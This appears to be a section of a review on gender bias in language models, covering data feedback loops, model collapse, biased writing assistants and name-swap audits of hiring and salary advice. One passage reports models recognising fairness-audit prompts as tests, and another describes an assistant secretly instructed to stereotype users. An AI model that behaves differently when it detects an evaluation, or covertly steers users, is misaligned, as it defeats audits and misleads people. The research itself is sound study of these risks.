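### How reuse can enlarge a skew

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about engineers. Of these, 70% use "he", and no sentence contains any other clue to gender. In each round, people write 100 new sentences, 70% of them with "he", and a model trained on the corpus writes 400. Developers add all 500 to the corpus and train a new model.

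A model that samples faithfully writes "he" in about 70% of its sentences, so the corpus stays where it was. A model that always gives the majority answer writes "he" in all 400. After one round, 1,170 of the 1,500 sentences have "he", or 78%. The table also includes a model that overshoots its corpus by 5 percentage points every time:

| Share of "he" in the corpus | Faithful sampling | 5 points too high | Always the majority answer |
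|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After 1 round | 70% | 71% | 78% |
| After 5 rounds | 70% | 74% | 87% |
| After 10 rounds | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Eventual limit | 70% | 90% | 94% |

The corpus never reaches 100% because people keep adding sentences in the original proportions. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, turned this into a general limit. If people contribute m new examples per round, a model contributes k, and each model's output differs from its training data by at most δ, then:

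distance between the model's output and the original human data ≤ (m + k) / m × δ

In the example, (100 + 400) / 100 is 5, so an overshoot of 5 points can take the model at most 25 points above the original 70%. If people wrote half the new sentences, the limit would be 10 points. For the majority-answer model, δ is at least 30 points, so the formula gives no useful limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow with the corpus and that the mix of things people ask the model about stays the same.

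#### Gendered image labels

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on imSitu, the photo dataset earlier researchers had used to measure amplification. They started with 20,000 labelled images and added 5,000 per round, with a model labelling either half or four-fifths of the new ones. They looked at activities in which women made up 60–80% of the people shown.

Women were 70% of the people in the original labels for these activities, and 90% in the first model's labels. After 16 rounds, their share was 95% when the model labelled half the new images and 97% when it labelled four-fifths. Activities with a male majority became more male in the same way. Most of the increase, 20 points, came from the first model, before any of its labels had been reused. Feedback added another 5 to 7 points out of a possible 10.

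The drift was far smaller when the first model predicted a label only slightly too often. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that models labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The models also became more accurate as the collection grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

Their language test, on a small version of GPT-2, measured toxicity and repetition rather than gender. They used the average number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Feedback can also reduce a trait. Toxicity fell with beam search because the first model was already less toxic than its data.

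### Training on synthetic data

Taori and Hashimoto kept adding human examples. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied a harsher case, where each image generator learned only from images made by the previous one. Models trained this way gradually lose the rarer features of the original data and produce increasingly similar output, which is called model collapse.

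Wyllie and colleagues started with a collection of celebrity photographs in which 42% of the people were men. Within ten generations of models, men's share of the generated faces fell to zero. They describe this as the complete erasure of the "minoritized" group, but they gave men that label because the generators drifted towards women. A classifier counted the men and women, and it may have been unreliable on badly degraded faces. When they started with a second collection that had nearly equal numbers of men and women, the generated pictures also deteriorated, but the gender balance held. They conclude that it is hard to predict which group will come to dominate.

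Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. Choosing training batches with a more even mix of groups also preserved more of the men, though not in equal numbers. Wyllie and colleagues call their setup a worst case, since synthetic data in practice would come from many models rather than only the latest one.

#### A language model trained on its own biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), the newest test on gender, uses text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. It completed the openings of real biographies in the "continued" version and wrote new ones after seeing three real biographies in the "from examples" version.

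After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gap is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women, combined across occupations in a way that gives large differences extra weight:

| Training text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, continued, same model retrained | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
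| Own text, from examples, same model retrained | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Own text, continued, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Own text, from examples, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

In the control, shown in the last row, repeated training on human text didn't widen the gap, so the synthetic text is the likely cause. In the first version, the model's accuracy on nurses was 9 points higher for women than for men at the start and 43 points higher at the end. On attorneys, the gap in favor of men grew from about 21 points to 49. But the gap for surgeons disappeared and the gap for interior designers shrank, so the model didn't exaggerate every stereotype.

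The paper argues that fairness gets worse before general ability does, but the evidence is mixed. After one round, the gap had already widened while the score on a broad knowledge test had hardly moved. But in the first version, the gap grew most in the fourth round, when that score had already dropped from 42% to 34%. In the second version, the gap returned almost to its starting point as the knowledge score fell to 25%, about the same as guessing. The gaps also fluctuate between rounds, and the paper gives no error ranges for them.

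This experiment measured how well the model recognised men and women in each job, not how often it wrote about them, so it doesn't show amplification in the strict sense. It also tested only one very small model. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) studied a related loop, in which a model's output becomes its next prompt, and suggests that bias may settle at a similar level wherever it starts. If so, reducing bias in the initial examples would help only temporarily.

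### Younger women in images and résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. Some of the collections recorded celebrities' real ages, so viewers misjudging ages can't explain the gap there. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in images from the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger in those from Wikipedia.

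US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. The pattern was slightly stronger for high-status and well-paid occupations (correlations of only about 0.1). Text had a similar pattern: in GPT-2 Large, the more closely a social category, such as "intern" or "chief of staff", was associated with men, the more closely it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Because the baseline is the workforce, this isn't evidence of amplification.

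#### What an image search does to beliefs

To test whether such images affect people, the researchers randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples and guitars. The first group uploaded a picture for each occupation and then estimated the average age of people who do that job. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

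That figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which one to upload. Someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a picture to match. Comparison with the control group, which didn't see pictures of occupations, is a better guide. In that group, people who thought a job was mostly female guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. Searching for pictures widened this difference by 0.84 years. The effect is modest, and the experiment can't show how long it lasted because participants gave their answers straight after uploading the pictures.

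#### ChatGPT's invented applicants

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran a swap test on ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) in June 2024. They asked for 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women. Over 30 years, that difference amounts to 1.2 points, which could matter only in a close ranking. Young women scored higher than young men. ChatGPT had written different careers for the applicants, so the scores don't show how it would judge identical résumés. An assumption made while writing the résumés can still affect the scores,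 because a résumé with less experience may score lower even if the grader ignores gender.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant's bias reaches the text people write with it. They gave 123 university students a short biography of a fictional student and asked them to write an essay planning that person's career. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, while others had to consult a version of Llama 3.3 at least three times.

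The researchers deliberately made one version of the assistant biased. Its hidden instructions told it to steer men towards stereotypically male jobs and women towards stereotypically female ones without admitting it. The neutral version had instructions to consider only experience and skills and to avoid stereotypes. A classifier then counted the sentences about agency:

| Students wrote with | Agency in essays about men | Agency in essays about women | Job matched the gender stereotype |
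|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Deliberately biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant mainly changed the essays about women. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence slightly lower than users of the neutral version rated theirs. So students can pass on a strong bias without realising it. The result is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, which are not instructed to stereotype anyone.

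Students who wrote alone also described men as more agentic, and the gap was smallest with the neutral assistant. Hossain and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a carefully instructed assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping, but the share of stereotyped jobs did not differ significantly between students who wrote alone and those who used the neutral assistant. The researchers measured the essays rather than the students' beliefs, so the students may have borrowed the assistant's wording without changing their minds.

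They contrast their result with a 2023 experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues, in which students reviewed one another's work in German with an AI assistant. Neither the assistant nor the students' writing had measurable gender bias.

#### Suggestions of a few words

Predictive text gives people much less to copy. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III presented at a conference in 2026, tested its effect on people writing short stories. According to Hossain and colleagues, biased suggestions increased the stereotyped content of the stories, but suggestions that went against the stereotype didn't cancel out the writers' own tendencies. So removing bias from a model may not be enough to remove it from what people write with the model.

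In two of the scenarios, teacher and town hall, male and female characters differed significantly in communion when writers had suggestions, but not when they wrote alone. But there were more than four times as many stories with suggestions, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. The test statistics imply that the differences were about as large, or larger, without suggestions.

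### The missing evidence from deployed systems

So far, only simulations have shown a gender skew growing over repeated rounds of training. Each experiment with people tested a single step, either the effect of images on their beliefs or the effect of an AI assistant on their essays. None of these studies followed a public model's output into a later model's training corpus and measured the skew in both.

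Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began marking their translation system's output because they worried about training the system on its own translations. A translator that turns a neutral pronoun into "he" for a doctor could, in principle, later learn from its own sentence. But according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, an account of the age study, AI companies' secrecy about their training methods makes it nearly impossible to trace exactly how ChatGPT acquired its bias.

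It is uncertain in which direction a real feedback loop would shift gender bias. Many recent models write mostly about women when asked for stories in English, so training on those stories would add women to the corpus, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the link between gender and occupation. Testing this would require records of which model produced which text, and Wyllie and colleagues recommend that people who collect data start keeping them.

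## 2024–2026: name-swap audits of hiring and career advice

An audit is a systematic swap test of a model that makes decisions or advises on them. Since 2024, researchers have used audits to test how models score job applicants, choose between them, write their résumés and advise them on pay. Several audits of hiring decisions found that models slightly favored women, but tests of salary advice found that they suggested lower pay for women than for equally qualified men.

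### Scoring applicants and choosing between them

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to score about 361,000 résumés. They chose each applicant's experience, education and skills at random and added a name that suggested a gender and a race. Since the qualifications were random, a consistent difference between men's and women's scores must come from the names.

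All five models gave women higher scores, whatever their race. *AI in hiring*, the researchers' own summary on VoxDev, reports an advantage of about 0.45 points out of 100 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the models also scored Black men below white men with the same qualifications, by about 0.30 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The size of the gender gap can therefore depend on race, as in Kline and colleagues' study of employers.

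In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models job descriptions, each with two résumés from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. The models had to pick the more suitable candidate instead of scoring each one. Every pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender could benefit from having the better résumé. All 22 models consistently favoured the candidates with women's names.

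Two other audits found similar results. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing large language models*, changed application materials to suggest different genders and races, and found that models rated women slightly higher. The pattern persisted when they varied the materials and the wording of the task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, also had models score résumés and reported bias against men, which they call "reverse" gender bias.

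But the preference isn't universal. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), models wrote emails about the outcome of job applications across 300 names and 41 occupations. Some models favoured men for stereotypically male jobs and women for stereotypically female ones, but the pattern varied with the model, the job and the prompt. *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of candidates affects a model's choice, lists earlier studies that variously found little bias, a systematic preference for men, a preference for women, and results that depended on the context.

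### Salary targets and negotiation advice

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested what models tell people preparing to negotiate a job offer. Their first experiment used 6,000 open-ended prompts modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. The prompts stated the user's gender, age and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average.

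The second experiment used 80,000 prompts and conveyed gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The average gap was $5,820. Each model answered 20,000 prompts, so Claude accounts for about two-thirds of that average, and the gaps for the other three models average about $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore emphasize that all four models favored men more than they emphasize the average size of the gap.

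The models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women.

Salary was only part of the advice. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from most to least important. An odds ratio above 1 means that the models tended to rank an item higher for women:

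| Item to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Help with relocation | 0.63 |
| Shares in the company | 0.61 |

Ten items ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. The open-ended advice had a similar pattern. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement. None of the prompts referred to children or family plans.

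Born and colleagues also asked 500 Americans how strongly each item suggested a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models tended to give men the breadwinner items and women the caregiver items (a correlation of −0.71, negative because of the direction of the scales).

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are responding to the objection that the models may only have been predicting what men and women tend to want, since women may, on average, care more about flexible hours. They add that people's preferences depend partly on what their workplaces reward. The objection is also weaker for salary targets than for flexible hours, since few people would choose a lower salary for the same job.

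Each piece of advice can look reasonable on its own, and users don't see what the model would have told someone of the other gender. The experiments didn't test whether people follow the advice. They used only names that suggest white Americans, so the gaps may differ for other groups.

### Résumés that models both write and judge

For *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had language models write résumés, score them and recommend salaries. The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). That works out at 60 per occupation for each of six models. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to a Russian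 news report, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026).

#### Writing

The researchers randomly assigned a gender to each applicant and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The models more often described women than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom leads to promotion.

After removing names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, the researchers trained a classifier to predict each applicant's gender from the remaining words. It was right 81% of the time. A similar classifier was right for 65–68% of the edited online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had studied, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the texts and classifiers differ. But those biographies described real careers, which could differ between men and women for many reasons, whereas the differences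 in the Bocconi experiment came from the models.

A classifier can succeed by picking up harmless differences in wording, so its accuracy doesn't show that the differences would matter to an employer. The scoring stage tested more directly whether they would.

#### Scoring

Averaged over all 98 occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores almost disappeared. It was clear in occupations where one gender was rare:

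| Women's share of the occupation | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | About 2.7% lower |
| Over 80% | About 2.7% higher |
| All occupations together | Almost the same |

The models therefore penalised whichever gender was in the minority. This was partly because they gave the same résumé a different score when only the stated gender changed, which is unequal treatment in the strict sense. The wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. A woman applying for a male-dominated job could lose points for both reasons.

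A gap of 2.7% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose that men applying for a mechanic's job score 75 out of 100 on average and women score 73, which is about 2.7% lower. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the employer sets the cut-off so that 20% of the men pass:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
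| 20 points | 20% | 17% |
| 10 points | 20% | 15% |
| 5 points | 20% | 11% |

If most applicants get similar scores, a two-point difference changes whether many of them pass the cutoff. In the researchers' simulation of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in occupations where women made up less than 10% of workers.

#### Recommending pay

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these differences are far smaller than the real pay gap. They could still matter if an applicant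 treats the recommended salary as impartial and asks for less.

When names replaced the explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in the occupations with large pay gaps. The sixth, GPT-5.4, recommended higher pay for women in those occupations. Born and colleagues found that a related model, GPT-5.4-mini, recommended higher pay for men when only names and pronouns indicated gender. The two studies used different occupations and prompts, so neither result establishes how OpenAI's models treat women in general.

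#### How firm the occupation pattern is

The researchers registered their plans in advance, which normally makes it harder to search the data for a striking result. The public part of the registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists two outcomes, gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates. It doesn't mention the share of women in each occupation, and the analysis plan isn't public, so readers can't check whether the researchers predicted that the penalty would fall on whichever gender was the minority in an occupation.

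In an earlier summary of work under the same title, presented at a seminar in December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that the effects were strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations and that the models discriminated against women overall. The average in the 2026 paper was near zero, which may be due to newer models or other changes to the experiment.

In an independent study, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 résumés typical of the Mexican labour market, in six occupational categories, and had a language model score them. They changed only the name and the stated gender. Résumés for truck driving jobs scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, while those for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman. The model also favoured women for chief financial officer, which didn't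 fit this pattern of gender stereotypes.

### Telling a model to be fair

In the Bocconi experiments, adding a prompt instruction to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. An instruction to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every kind of occupation, over seven times the original penalty. Kazemi and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when they asked models for balanced representation in scripts and podcasts.

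The neutral instruction's failure matters because, in Carrasco Farré's experience, many companies rely on such instructions. It may fail partly because it comes too late. If another model has already written a résumé that emphasises helpfulness, a model that ignores the stated gender still scores a résumé with that emphasis.

Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés they wrote for men and women more alike, probably because the models had less to invent, but the bias in scoring remained.

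Employers could also hide names and other signs of gender from the model. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, says this can reduce unfair treatment but recommends monitoring the results for each group as well. The Bocconi classifier's 81% accuracy supports that caution. Once a model has written a résumé knowing the applicant's gender, deleting the name doesn't remove traces of gender from the wording.

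### Where a candidate appears in the list

When a model compares applicants, their order can matter more than their gender. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of them.

If men and women were in the favoured position equally often, these two figures determine the rest:

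| Who was in the favoured position | Chose the woman | Chose the man |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 98% | 2% |
| The man | 12% | 88% |

If an audit always put candidates of the same gender in the favoured position, the model would seem to prefer that gender nearly always. Switching the order, or the names as Rozado did, prevents this mistake.

The table also shows that a preference for one position can hide a preference for one gender. GPT-4o-mini rarely rejected the candidate in the favoured position, but when it did, it was about five times as likely to choose a woman over a man as the reverse. The overall figure of 54.8% makes that preference look slight.

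Other models followed the order of the candidates less strictly. Llama 3 8B picked the candidate in the favoured position in 89.2% of comparisons between people of the same gender, but in only 72.3% of comparisons between a man and a woman. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku were 87.6% and 84.3%. Order still had a larger effect than gender in all three models.

### An audit that found no reliable difference

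Martin Lukk proposed in 2026 that question format could explain why audits disagree. In his experiment on allocating charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

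The researchers assigned 40 names to 12 profiles in each field, using five names for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated profiles one at a time from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked profiles in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering women against men and each of three minority groups against white applicants in every field and judgment format.

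None of the 36 differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, women did better under rating than under ranking by only 0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.14 to 0.20).

#### Could the test have missed a bias?

A null result means little unless the test could have found a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted biases of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish planted biases of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

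The ratings were more sensitive, and in hiring they could reliably detect a racial difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. The result is therefore good evidence against large biases in these five models, but it doesn't rule out small ones. The study also had only 12 hiring profiles, too few to show whether a penalty for women in some jobs cancelled out an advantage in others.

#### Effects of the audit's own design

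The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference linked to gender or race. These estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more, so the two effects are best described as similar in size. The order effect is far weaker than in GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the models are newer or because these rankings mixed profiles of different quality and allowed ties.

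Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. But the schedule for that part of the experiment had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points. The same mistake could as easily produce a false gender gap, so an audit has to check that male and female names have equally good résumés in every subset of its data.

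### Why the audits disagree

Carrasco Farré thinks the Bocconi result explains the conflict between earlier studies, because opposite biases in different occupations cancel out. The average then depends on which jobs an audit includes:

average gap = sum of (share of the audit devoted to each job × gap in that job)

The average gender gap an audit reports can depend on which jobs it includes. Suppose a model scores women 2.7% lower than men in every male-dominated job and 2.7% higher in every female-dominated one. Women would score 1.35% lower on average across 30 male-dominated jobs and 10 female-dominated ones, but 1.35% higher if those numbers were reversed. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, and Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should check them one occupation at a time.

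Occupation doesn't explain all the differences, though. In the Bocconi study, women had almost the same average scores as men but lower average pay recommendations, and both results covered the same range of jobs. The results evidently also depend on what researchers ask the models to do. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when comparing applicants but penalised them when setting salaries. This may be because developers train models to avoid obvious discrimination between candidates, while salary figures still follow the pay gaps described in the training text. None of these studies tested that explanation.

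Results also depend on whether a model may declare a tie. Rozado's models had to choose one of two candidates, so even a tiny preference, applied consistently, could produce a clear majority for women. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and showed models four copies of an application, the models tied them every time, whether the copies differed only in name, only in a hobby or only in neighbourhood. A forced choice is better at exposing a slight preference, but it is weak evidence of how much that preference would matter between applicants who really differ.

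#### Names, labels and realistic prompts

The cue used to signal gender can change the result, as it did for GPT 5.4's salary recommendations and in the 14.8-million-prompt study that Young and Matthews cite. Two audits that use different cues may therefore disagree even if both are correct.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the prompts they had been given earlier and asked them to describe the purpose in their own words. The models described 89% of the sets of applications that differed only in name as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the sets in which the applications also varied in quality, and none of the single applications. However, they were just as likely to call a set a fairness test when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models rated the copies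 equally because they recognised a test or because the applications were the same.

The results were very different when the question was multiple-choice. When the options included "a test of fairness", models chose it for 70% of the varied sets and for 74% of similar sets that contained no contrast between groups. Listing that option evidently encouraged the models to choose it.

The amount of information in a prompt may also matter. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations. They found that post-training made models give more credit for skills and work experience, and that this increase was larger for women than for men. When an application lacked such information, disadvantaged groups lost more. A woman could therefore do better than a man with the same résumé if it was detailed, but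 did worse if it was sparse.

Laboratory prompts also leave out much of a real hiring system. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models for only a number and switched off their step-by-step reasoning where possible. An employer's product might add its own instructions, company criteria and a human reviewer. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* argues that tests of open models can approximate commercial systems because some of those systems use the same kinds of model. That is a reason to take the audits seriously, but none of them measured how many real applicants lost a job.

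### From an audit result to its cause

A name-swap test compares two outputs of a finished model, so it can't identify which of several parts of the system produced a gender gap. Carrasco Farré attributes the gap in the Bocconi study to unbalanced training text, saying that AI isn't neutral because it learned from a labour market that isn't neutral either. The pattern fits his explanation, because the models favoured men where men are common and women where women are common.

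Born and colleagues list four possible sources of the gap they found in salary advice, but say their audit can't distinguish between them: the original training text, post-training, hidden instructions in the product and the method of choosing words. One of the Bocconi instructions, a request to favour women, moved scores much further than the original bias did, which shows how large the effect of hidden instructions could be. A product with such an instruction would fail an audit even if its model had learned from perfectly balanced text.

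Gaebler and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the preference for women in their audit, but they couldn't test this. Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that post-training plays a role. They compared post-trained models with matching base models and found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 325%, so a one-point advantage would become about 4.25 points. They call this amplification, but they measure it against the base model, so the figure doesn't show how either version relates to its training corpus. It does imply that the base models already gave women some advantage, which post-training can't explain.

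The direction of a gap isn't a reliable clue to whether the training text caused it, either. Most occupations in the Dolma corpus appeared more often with male words, yet many audits found a preference for women. The training text could still be the cause, because a corpus can mention men more often without describing them more favourably. For example, it could mention far more male applicants but describe female ones as more conscientious.

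An audit also can't show amplification without a measurement of the training corpus. For example, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues studied which occupations GPT-5 suggests to young Italian graduates and how it describes ideal candidates, and they warn that such models could make existing stereotypes worse. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's training text, so outside researchers can't tell whether the model's suggestions are more stereotyped than that text.

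To find the source of a gap, Born and colleagues recommend changing the training data under controlled conditions, comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training, or examining the model's internal workings. Researchers could test the effect of training data by repeating the pronoun experiment on Pythia, then giving the same résumé test to the models trained with and without the pronoun swap.
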